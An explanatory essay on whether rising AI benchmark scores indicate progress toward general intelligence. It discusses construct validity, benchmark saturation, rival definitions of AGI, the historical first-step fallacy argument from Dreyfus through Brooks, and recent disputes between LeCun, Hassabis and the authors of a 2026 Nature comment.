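# Does progress on AI benchmarks bring general intelligence closer?

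## The question and its terms

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI systems. The tasks might be a few thousand exam questions or a few hundred faults to repair in real software. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have quickly improved their scores on most well-known benchmarks. Many people see this as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks. Others think the scores measure something real that could keep growing without bringing AGI any closer.

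The question is difficult because AI models can improve greatly in one ability and not at all in another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on ten broad abilities worth ten points each. The mathematics score rose from 4 to 10, the maximum. Both models scored 0 in long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it.

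Elsewhere in the table, the scores for memory retrieval and speed also did not change, but reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose from 0 to 7, hearing from 0 to 6 and vision from 0 to 4. The total rose from 27 to 57 out of 100. The zero applies to those two systems and may not hold for the stronger models released since GPT-5.

AI models can improve at tasks where they seemed stuck. In July 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of its Gemini Deep Think model had earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Two months later, The Decoder's news report *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* covered ClockBench, a test built from 180 pictures of analog clocks. The best model scored 13.3%, and people scored 89.1%. By the time of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly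 survey of the field, the top model was reading about half the clocks correctly. That is still far below the human score, but it shows that the low scores of September 2025 did not reflect a permanent limit.

### What a benchmark score is evidence of

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is the number of exact matches with the correct answers. An evaluator sees only the answers and the count, and has to infer the reasoning. That inference is only as good as the test's construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures.

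AIME, an American mathematics contest, bars calculators, so the people who set it pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good AIME score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues note are difficult for language models. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. About 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers commonly report a score on mathematics problems as if it were the same thing as mathematical ability. On *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, a leaderboard page for a set of very hard academic questions,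 Scale AI warns that a high score would not alone suggest AGI.

The AIME case also introduces two terms for discussing how widely a score applies. A task is in distribution when it resembles what a system was trained on. Transfer is improvement on one task from training on another, as when studying Latin makes Italian easier to learn. If a model learned its arithmetic from contest problems, easy numbers are in distribution but large ones may not be, so its ability to handle large numbers would depend on transfer.

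Benchmarks also stop being informative when they saturate, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the leading models are statistically indistinguishable, and one near 0 means that the test still ranks them. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model gets 92% and the fifth gets 90%. The formula treats the 10,000 questions as if there were only 100, the square root of that number, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which is "high" on the paper's scale. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks in the study showed saturation.

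That calculation does not include human performance. Models that have all passed human level can still differ measurably, and models can also cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. They add that saturation does mean a task is "solved" if the benchmark was valid, so the question is again one of construct validity.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

The most familiar meaning of general intelligence is competence across most human cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on about a century of test data. Their definition leaves out physical skills and economic value. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*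 (2026), a comparison of rival AGI definitions, concludes that the systems in the 2025 study do not meet this definition. It requires parity across all the abilities, and the systems have jagged profiles, which combine superhuman strengths with weaknesses that ordinary people do not have.

A second meaning is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system learns new tasks given how much prior knowledge and experience it needs. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a formal definition along these lines in 2019. Under this meaning, the skills a system already has matter little to how intelligent it is.

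The third is statistical. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. They use factor analysis to extract a single dimension, called the general factor or g, that accounts for much of the shared variation. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that AI models show much the same pattern, with some doing better across the board than others.

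A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. A bright ten-year-old learns new things quickly but is far less capable than an educated adult. A company could buy expert training data for one profession after another and build a very competent system that learns no faster than it did at the start. The general factor, g, describes differences between systems, so it leaves out any ability on which they all score the same. If every model scores 0 on long-term memory, those scores cannot correlate with anything, and a model with no long-term memory could rank first on g.

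GPT-5 seems closer to general intelligence than GPT-4 if the term means competence, since its total score was roughly double GPT-4's. If it means learning efficiency, the two most relevant scores give mixed evidence. The score for reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose from 0 to 7, but the score for memory storage, which tests the capacity to go on learning, stayed at 0. Neither score measures efficiency directly, because neither takes into account how much experience the system needed. If it means a general factor, two models are too few to tell, because that factor exists only in the pattern of scores across many systems.

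### Two views of rising scores

On the continuum view, benchmark gains bring general human-level competence closer, and weaknesses such as clock reading are ones that progress reaches late. On the different-kind view, benchmark gains build a capability that can grow without bringing that competence closer. Someone who holds this view can still grant that the capability is powerful, valuable or dangerous. People on the two sides disagree about where the capability leads, so they make different predictions.

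| | Continuum view | Different-kind view |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Training on some tasks also lifts abilities that nobody trained | Gains stay close to the tasks and data that developers trained on |
| New tasks | Models that lead on old tests do well at the first attempt on unfamiliar ones | Scores drop on an unfamiliar kind of task and recover once developers train for it |
| Real work | Usefulness on the job rises with scores, perhaps after a delay | Scores keep rising while performance on whole jobs falls behind |

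Both views predict that average scores will rise, so a rising average cannot settle the matter. Neither can the recovery on clocks. Models may have got better at seeing in general, or a developer may have added many clock pictures to the training data, and the score would look the same. Telling these apart requires knowing what a system trained on, or using a test that its developers could not have prepared for.

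The newest evidence on simple tasks also doesn't clearly favor either the different-kind view or the continuum view. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to stay right across repeated runs and close variants of the same question. If the different-kind view is right, we would expect models to fail on slight variants of questions they have just answered. But the benchmark kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong, so it does not show how common such failures are in ordinary use. Google's accompanying announcement, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports "significant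 progress" on the test over the previous six months, which fits the continuum view.

A weakness can also return. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted, a fault he had thought was in the past. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he says that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. If he is right, the model got better at hard problems but worse at an ordinary ability, and a simple version of the continuum view does not allow for this.

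Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, so most scores are only indirect evidence about real work, the last row of the table.

### What "closer" means: an example with three abilities

Suppose general intelligence consisted of three abilities and a typical person scored 10 on each. A system starts at (4, 2, 2). Its developers improve only the first ability, so the system moves to (9, 2, 2) and then to (15, 2, 2). The last column below gives the straight-line distance from the human profile, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. For the final system, that is √(5² + 8² + 8²), or about 12.4.

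| Profile | Average | Harmonic mean | Weakest ability | Distance from (10, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 2) | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2 | 12.8 |
| (9, 2, 2) | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 11.4 |
| (15, 2, 2) | 6.3 | 2.8 | 2 | 12.4 |

The average keeps rising and reaches the human level of 10 at (26, 2, 2), with two abilities still at a fifth of the human level. That result is acceptable only if strengths can compensate for weaknesses. If they cannot, the weakest ability is the right measure, and it has not improved. The harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, lies between these two measures. It rises slowly but cannot reach 3 while the other two abilities stay at 2.

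Whether a model's strengths can compensate for its weaknesses depends partly on the task. Developers already work around missing long-term memory by giving models very long context windows, which let them consult more text at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. For a job that takes an hour, the missing memory may not matter.

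The distance column instead falls from 12.8 to 11.4 and then rises to 12.4, only because the first ability has passed the human level. That rise is correct if the target is likeness to humans, since 15 is as far from 10 as 5 is, but if the target is competence, a strength should not count against the system. Counting only the shortfalls gives 12.8, 11.4 and 11.3, and further gains in the first ability change nothing once that ability has reached the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues treat competence as the target, since their definition reads "match or exceed", and they cap each ability at ten points. A system with no memory therefore cannot reach 100, however good it is at mathematics, though it could still reach 90.

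*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) examines the same question using the published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. It uses the generalized mean, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. This is the ordinary average at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the weakest score as p falls further. GPT-5 gets 58 at p = 1 (the table by Hendrycks and colleagues gives 57), 50 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = −1. Its score averaged over the range from −1 to 1 is 24, less than half its ordinary average but still well above GPT-4's 7. The exact figure deserves little weight because it depends partly on the tiny positive constant that Fourati substitutes for zeros to keep the formula working.

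All of these calculations also assume that a point is worth the same everywhere on a scale, which is not true of benchmark points. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores four. Scores can rank systems without showing how far apart they are. The same objection applies to the three-ability example. If we relabel the top of the first scale so that 15 becomes 10.5, every ranking stays the same, but the final distance is 11.3 instead of 12.4, so the system now seems to have moved slightly closer to the human profile. The two abilities that stayed at 2 still show no change after any such relabelling, because equal scores remain equal.

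## The argument that early success does not show the goal is nearer

By the 1960s, critics of AI were warning that success on particular tasks does not show how much work remains. The warning grew out of work on machine translation. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary, a program that replaced words and phrases one at a time with equivalents in another language. Many researchers came to believe that a working translator was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought they had misjudged their progress. They had solved many problems quickly, he wrote, but "just the simplest ones", and the "few" that remained were very hard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted this explanation in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

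Suppose good translation requires solving 100 kinds of problem, and a program handles 90 of them after a year. If the other ten are like the first 90, the researchers need about six more weeks. But if they require knowledge of the world, such as whether the "pen" in a sentence is for writing or for keeping pigs, the 90% figure does not help predict when the translator will be ready. Dreyfus reported that five government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research in ten years, and he considered machine translation AI's most unequivocal failure.

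He found the same pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition. One of his cases was Herbert Gelernter's program, which proved theorems of school geometry in 1959. A year later Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did so in that time.

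The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell updated the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She credits the term "first-step fallacy" to Bar-Hillel and takes her definition from a 2012 paper by Dreyfus on the history of such fallacies. Dreyfus describes the mistake as assuming that all work on computer intelligence lies along one line that ends in AI, so that even a trivial improvement brings AI closer. The argument's best-known image, a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be on its way to the moon, comes from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer. Mitchell's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, each of which people described as a step toward something much more general.

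### A weak claim and a strong one

People who reason from a narrow success to general intelligence usually leave a premise unstated. In full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A system has improved at some task.
2. A general intelligence could do that task.
3. The methods behind the improvement would, if developers kept extending them, also produce the other abilities that general intelligence requires.
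4. Therefore general intelligence is nearer.

Early success shows that general intelligence is nearer only if the methods behind it can be extended to other tasks. A chess program could get better every year even if its methods were useful for nothing else.

Critics of this reasoning make two claims that are easy to run together. The weak claim is that success does not by itself show that the goal is nearer. Its argument is short:

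1. A narrow success can happen whether or not the methods behind it lead on to general intelligence.
2. Therefore the success alone cannot show that they do.

This is a matter of logic, and someone who holds the continuum view can accept all of it. The strong claim is that there is a discontinuity on the path:

1. General intelligence requires some particular ability.
2. Current methods cannot produce that ability, however far developers extend them.
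3. Therefore current methods will stop short of general intelligence.

That argument supports the different-kind view, but both of its premises are empirical, so they need evidence about a particular obstacle. Mitchell calls it a fallacy to think that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence", which sounds like the strong claim. But her examples of overexcited announcements support only the weak one, and elsewhere in the paper she calls it an open debate whether more data and larger networks would be enough.

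Even the weak claim is easy to overstate, because early success can be evidence without being proof. Suppose someone thinks a method is equally likely to lead to general intelligence or to stop short, and that it would pass a certain test 90% of the time if it leads there and 80% of the time if it stops short. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the method leads there from 50% to only 53%. If the figures were 60% and 10%, perhaps because the test was of an unfamiliar kind, a pass would raise it to 86%. These figures are invented, but by the same reasoning, a first success on a task that researchers picked because it looked feasible should change people's estimates very little, while a success that would be surprising from a narrow system should change them a lot.

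"Nearer" is also ambiguous. The forum post *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* describes someone who climbs Mount Everest as a start on a trip to the moon. The climber is about 9 kilometres closer, out of 384,000, but has done none of the work needed to get there. Similarly, a system's average benchmark score can rise without any progress on the hard part.

One commenter under the post replied that when nobody knows how to attack the real problem, it can be right to work on adjacent problems, even ones that may prove pointless, until the key parts of the real problem become clear. Another pointed out that, logistics aside, the top of Everest would be a good place to launch a rocket. These replies count against the conclusion, often drawn from the strong claim, that work on current methods brings general intelligence no nearer. Even if those methods can't reach it, work on them may produce tools or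 reveal missing pieces that whoever invents the next method will need. That would bring the goal nearer, though nobody could tell from the scores how much nearer.

### Dreyfus's obstacle and Papert's answer

Dreyfus made the strong form of this argument, and he thought the obstacle was common sense. He divided it into three abilities that he thought only people had: staying dimly aware of many background facts, telling what is essential from what is accidental, and acting without first resolving every ambiguity. His example was betting on a horse race, where the horse might be allergic to goldenrod or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A computer that tried to check every such fact would never finish, but if it skipped some, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. He concluded that whole areas of intelligent activity would require "computers of an entirely different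 sort".

The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He did not dispute the weak claim, and granted that a program which does just one thing well is not intelligent in the way a person is. He objected to the strong claim. He pointed out that people at a racetrack also overlook facts and lose money, so Dreyfus was asking computers for an ability that humans lack. Dreyfus had also inferred a discontinuity partly from the field's supposed stagnation, but his evidence of stagnation came mostly from the earliest programs. A newer chess program by Richard Greenblatt beat Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. Papert added that even if the old programs had failed because the tasks were beyond their computers, a computer with a million times the capacity might still succeed.

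Papert also accused Dreyfus of what he called the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to declare a procedure impossible because one cannot think how it would work. Dreyfus had argued that the meaning of a word depends on its context, while the context depends on the meanings of the words, so a computer would need each before it could work out the other. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other in both equations, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Dreyfus had found a reason why a program could not fix the meanings one at a time, but his argument did not rule out a program that fixed them together.

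Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier:

| Barrier | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Turing | No finite machine can do the task at all |
| Theory | People do not yet know how to do it |
| Economic | People have an approach but not the money or computing power |
| People | Too few capable researchers are working on it |

Dreyfus's argument required a Turing barrier, but any of the other three kinds of barrier would have produced the failures he cited. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, a response to the recent revival of interest in Dreyfus, Stager and Martinez argue that inferring a Turing barrier from those failures was his central error. The barriers in chess, translation and face recognition all turned out to be theory barriers. Computers have also passed several tests that researchers designed to require common sense.

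Those later successes do not show that the 1960s optimists were right, however. According to Stager and Martinez, face recognition became possible once researchers had better mathematical tools for representing images and trained systems on large amounts of data. Few people would call this new method an extension of the programs that Dreyfus criticized. He was wrong about what digital computers could do, but he may have been right that the programs of his day were not progress toward it. Someone who predicts today that language models will fall short of general intelligence can avoid his mistake if the prediction is about a method and not about computers in general.

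A second difficulty with the strong claim is how to describe an obstacle. In his preface to *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), Oettinger, the maker of the mechanical dictionary, observed that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of "impenetrable barriers", when it might be normal for hard problems. He thought new evidence could someday settle the matter either way. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books identified the disputed principle as the idea that moving from simple problems to complex ones is only a matter of moving from less to more. Dreyfus rejected this principle, but the reviewer thought his arguments left the issue open.

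One of the reviewer's objections was that some of Dreyfus's obstacles only restated the failures they were meant to explain. Solving a complex problem already involves telling the essential from the inessential, so saying that machines cannot do this does not explain why they cannot solve such problems. An obstacle explains a failure only if we can describe and check for the obstacle separately from the failure. The reviewer wanted studies of partial abilities and of simpler animals, to find out which parts of intelligence can exist without the rest.

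### Whether language models are narrow

The first-step fallacy is about narrow successes, so the argument is weaker when applied to a system that isn't narrow. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this objection to Mitchell's use of GPT-3. He granted that people underestimate the gap between tasks with nearly unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But GPT-3 was capable of few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt and the model often carries on correctly with no further training. Deep Blue could not have learned another game from a few examples, so GPT-3 fits poorly beside it on a list of narrow achievements.

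The objection is a good one, but it does not establish the missing premise that the methods can be extended. Few-shot learning shows that one system can do many tasks its developers did not separately prepare it for. It does not show that those tasks were very different from anything in the training text, and a system could do a wide range of tasks without being able to acquire every ability that people have.

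A 2021 forum post, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, points out that even narrow methods carry over to some extent, since Google DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played Go, to MuZero, which also learned Atari games. The post then guesses that chess amounts to 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 to 1%, which would put GPT-3 three powers of ten above chess and only two below 100%. This calculation cannot support the continuum view, because it assumes that chess, GPT-3 and human intelligence belong on a single scale, which is the point in dispute. The post also accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, on the grounds that researchers tend to fit their methods too closely to the task at hand and then expect progress to continue at the same rate.

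In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from an online course, Bergstrom and West make the strong claim about language models and name three obstacles. The first is that rare situations do not appear in the training data, so a self-driving car may hit an overturned trailer that a learner driver would know to stop for. They also expect developers to run out of text written by people, and models trained on the output of earlier models to degrade over successive rounds, an effect known as model collapse.

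Unlike several of Dreyfus's obstacles, these obstacles can be checked separately from the failures they are supposed to explain. Bergstrom and West say model collapse would not be a serious problem if developers could reliably detect machine-written text and remove it from the training data, so in Papert's terms it is a gap in technique. The difficulty with rare situations is closer to a real discontinuity, since Bergstrom and West think it will persist without "an underlying logical model" or some form of embodiment.

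In their lesson, Bergstrom and West mock several hopes, including the idea that language models can't do mathematics yet but will only get better. Models did get better at it, as Gemini's result at the Mathematical Olympiad shows. The optimists' reasoning may still have been poor, because a prediction can come true without being justified. But a critic who had named mathematics as the obstacle would have been wrong.

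### Brooks's aircraft and rockets

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI research with the history of flight. In his analogy, the work that began in 1956 produced balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning added an engine about ten years before he wrote. Brooks expects the resulting aircraft to change trade, war and ordinary life as much as real ones did. But he places human-level intelligence on the Moon, which aircraft cannot reach however much engineers improve them. That takes rockets, which share some technology with aircraft but work on different principles.

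He adds that we do not know how hard the problem will turn out to be, or how deep our "gravity well" is. For planets of the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter. If Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit, and if it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be enough.

The rocket equation shows how quickly reaching orbit gets harder as a planet gets larger. A rocket's mass with fuel, divided by its mass without fuel, must equal e^(v/u), where v is the speed it has to reach and u is the speed of its exhaust. For a low orbit around Earth, v is about 7.9 kilometres per second, and u is about 4.4 for a good chemical engine. If we ignore air resistance, the ratio is about 6. Doubling the planet's diameter at the same density doubles v, which squares the ratio to 36, and doubling it again gives about 1,300. An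 engine that is adequate on Earth would be hopeless on a large enough planet, however well engineers had built it. Brooks says that two hundred years ago nobody could have made a convincing case for or against chemical rockets reaching the Moon.

That part of the analogy supports the weak claim, and it should make people on both sides less certain about AI. Brooks himself is certain that even a hundred years of improvements to current methods will not be enough. The analogy can't justify this certainty. We know that aircraft cannot fly to the Moon because wings need air and there is none in space, but nobody has yet found a comparable fact about language models. Brooks says openly that he held his belief before he found the analogy.

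The comparison to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon has the same problem. It is persuasive because everyone already knows that trees stop far short of the moon. If the goal were fruit near the top of the tree, the same climb would be real progress. A critic who compares language models to the monkey assumes that general intelligence is like the moon rather than the fruit, which is what the critic needed to show.

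A reader who commented on Brooks's post argued that the Moon comparison also assumes partial progress is worthless. A partial trip to the Moon is worthless because there is almost nothing along the way, but there may be many partial minds between current AI and human-level AI that are useful in themselves and instructive to build. The reader suggested organic chemistry as a better comparison. People once thought that the molecules of living things required a vital force, and chemists gradually learned to make more and more complicated ones.

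### A ladder that is too short and one that is unfinished

Brooks describes his analogy as a more detailed version of an older story about people who try to reach the Moon by building ever longer ladders. Someone halfway up cannot tell a ladder that can never be long enough from one that just needs more rungs. The clearest way to show that it can never be long enough would be to find a fact like the missing air. Computer science has proofs that no program can do certain things, such as decide whether any given statement in formal logic is valid. But as Papert remarked, people cannot do that either, so the proof does not separate machines from us.

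Average scores can rise whether or not current methods can lead to general intelligence, so without a proof, the evidence has to come from tests of the specific obstacle that critics name. For Bergstrom and West, that obstacle is rare situations. Researchers could write down a varied set of them in advance, confirm that nothing similar is in the training data, and test each new generation of models. If models kept improving on ordinary situations but failed just as often on the rare ones, that would suggest that current methods cannot reach general intelligence. Two or three flat results would not be enough, since scores on reading clocks also looked stuck shortly before they rose. If the failure rate on rare situations fell even though developers had added no such cases to the training data, that would suggest that current methods could still get there with further development.

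In an intermediate case, models might improve only on the kinds of rare situation that developers had added to the training data. The answer would then depend on how many kinds there are and what each one costs to add. A rich company could work through a few thousand. But if new kinds kept turning up as fast as developers dealt with the old ones, current methods would face what Papert called an economic barrier, even though they could be made to handle any single situation.

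## Whether there is one kind of general intelligence to reach

The comparisons with ladders and rockets to the Moon treat general intelligence as a single goal and leave open only how to reach it. Some researchers deny that there is a single goal. If they are right, "closer to general intelligence" has no meaning until someone specifies which abilities count.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

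In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. His main example, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough of the possible continuations in memory.

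Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That would make it roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. As for chess, he was more impressed that people had invented it at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

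Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in every computable environment, and they take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task. They say neither describes human intelligence, because people have limited memory, time and attention and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

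People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. Suppose a rule gives a yes or a no for every possible set of answers to 40 yes-or-no questions. Writing it out takes 2^40 entries, or about 1.1 trillion. A memory of one trillion bits could represent fewer than one in 2^(99 billion) of the possible rules. But nearly all of those rules are random lists, which nobody would want to learn. The calculation shows that people are not universal learners, but it doesn't measure how general they are on tasks that have some pattern.

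The definition Hassabis used against LeCun has a different problem. It doesn't help measure progress, because a system can satisfy it and still be far from AGI. An old home computer with unlimited memory would satisfy it, and Hassabis says today's AI models do too, at least approximately. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. These positions are consistent because he has elsewhere defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. LeCun also said at Davos that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, so the two men's quarrel over the word "general" was not mainly about how good the models were.

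Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at any human task and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system learns, much as Chollet's definition emphasises efficiency. But a system may learn some tasks faster than others. If one system learns chemistry in a day and carpentry in a year, and another does the reverse, which one is ahead depends on which skill is more useful, and the paper does not define usefulness.

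The paper also argues that specialists will beat generalists. It cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best on average across all possible problems. That average includes problems with no pattern to learn, so the theorem does not limit how broad a useful system can be. The practical evidence is better. Training a system on several tasks can make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its capacity, and AlphaFold made large gains in predicting protein structure because its developers built it only for that. This is a reason to expect the best protein-folding system to be a specialist, but a broad system could still match people at most things without being the best at any.

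### Minds shaped by different pressures

The idea that minds differ in kind as well as in level is older than language models. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) argued against drawing one line between things that have minds and things that do not. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote (quoted in *The Book of Minds*, Ball, 2022). He wanted researchers to map the abilities of people, animals and machines, and the designs that produce them. In later work he added a second space, of the demands that different environments make. Comparing designs with these demands usually shows trade-offs, so it rarely gives a yes-or-no answer.

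The AI researcher Murray Shanahan took up the phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), where the space includes extraterrestrial minds and minds that could have evolved but never did. Traits that always occur together in people might occur separately in an AI, and if they do, we can no longer infer the rest from a test of one. We infer that someone who can explain a joke can also remember yesterday, because in people the two abilities nearly always go together, but nobody has justified the same inference for a machine.

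*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) equates minds with software and proves that there are infinitely many. This doesn't show how much any two minds differ, because there are also infinitely many programs that sort a list, and they all do the same job.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given a reason to think that language models and animals have very different kinds of intelligence. In an October 2025 interview, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, he said that AI developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate human data instead of evolving them. A month later, in *The space of minds*, he argued that evolution shaped animals to survive in a dangerous and social world, where failing at any one task could be fatal. Developers train language models first to imitate human text and then to earn rewards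 on sets of problems, and they also select for whatever keeps users coming back. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is not fatal to a model, so nothing forces it to be equally capable across tasks.

This explains why models would have jagged profiles, but minds with different origins can still develop similar abilities. Octopuses and humans, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately. They faced similar demands, though, and Karpathy argues that the demands on models are different. If he is right, models should become less jagged if developers start to penalise failure across a wide enough range of tasks. He told his interviewer that models could become more animal-like over time and that developers should work toward this. He calls language models a different kind of intelligence because of where they start and what shapes them, which doesn't rule out that they end up with the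 abilities people have.

### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego reached almost the opposite conclusion from LeCun's in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. They think that general intelligence exists, that individual people have it, and that current language models have it too. They define it as having "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", where breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. They use ordinary examples of intelligent people to judge how much is sufficient.

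Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the comment, lists what they do not require. A general intelligence need not be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain or surpass people. It need not have a body either, since Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not make him less intelligent. The evidence comes in three tiers:

- The first is adequate conversation, at the level of a Turing test. In one such test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
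- The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
- The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve.

The comment credits leading models with the first two tiers. It argues that requiring the third would be unfair because almost no person would reach it either.

The argument's weak point is that it relies on a different person to excuse each thing models lack. Hawking was intelligent though he could move very little, and people with false memories can be intelligent despite their errors. These cases do not show that anyone could have all the weaknesses at once and still count as a clear example of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models with one well-educated adult across all ten abilities, and GPT-5 fell well short of that standard.

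Critics of the comment made four other objections. One, from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is that the comment changes the definition of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and they cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Legg and Hutter meant all computable environments and considered human intelligence "far too limited" to set the standard, so people would fail this test too.

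Their second argument is that different processes can produce the same answer. In a study of judgements about news sources, models often agreed with people's final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while models tended to give confident ratings anyway. This is good evidence that agreement on ratings can hide a difference between people and models. The researchers found that difference by looking at more behaviour, though, so the study is a reason to doubt narrow tests, not behavioural evidence in general.

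Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects the usual behavioural evidence. He argues that we know how language models work, since developers optimise them to predict tokens (pieces of text), and that this explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. He would accept AGI only if a system behaved in ways that its known mechanism could not fully explain. This standard seems too strict. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained human thought in terms of neurons. We can also know that developers trained a model to predict text without knowing which abilities it acquired in the process.

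The writer Eryk Salvaggio argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) that it is circular to treat sounding like a person as proof of intelligence, because engineers design language models to sound like people. This is a strong objection to the Turing test but a much weaker one to tasks where success does not depend on imitation. Salvaggio himself grants, for example, that code either runs or doesn't.

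| Who | What general intelligence requires | Do people have it? | Do current models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Adapting to any computable task, within real limits | No | No |
| Hassabis, against LeCun | Being able in theory to learn anything computable | Yes | Yes, roughly |
| Hassabis, on AGI | Doing nearly any cognitive task that people can | Yes | "Nowhere near" (January 2026) |
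| Chen and co-authors | Breadth and depth like an individual person's | Yes | Yes |
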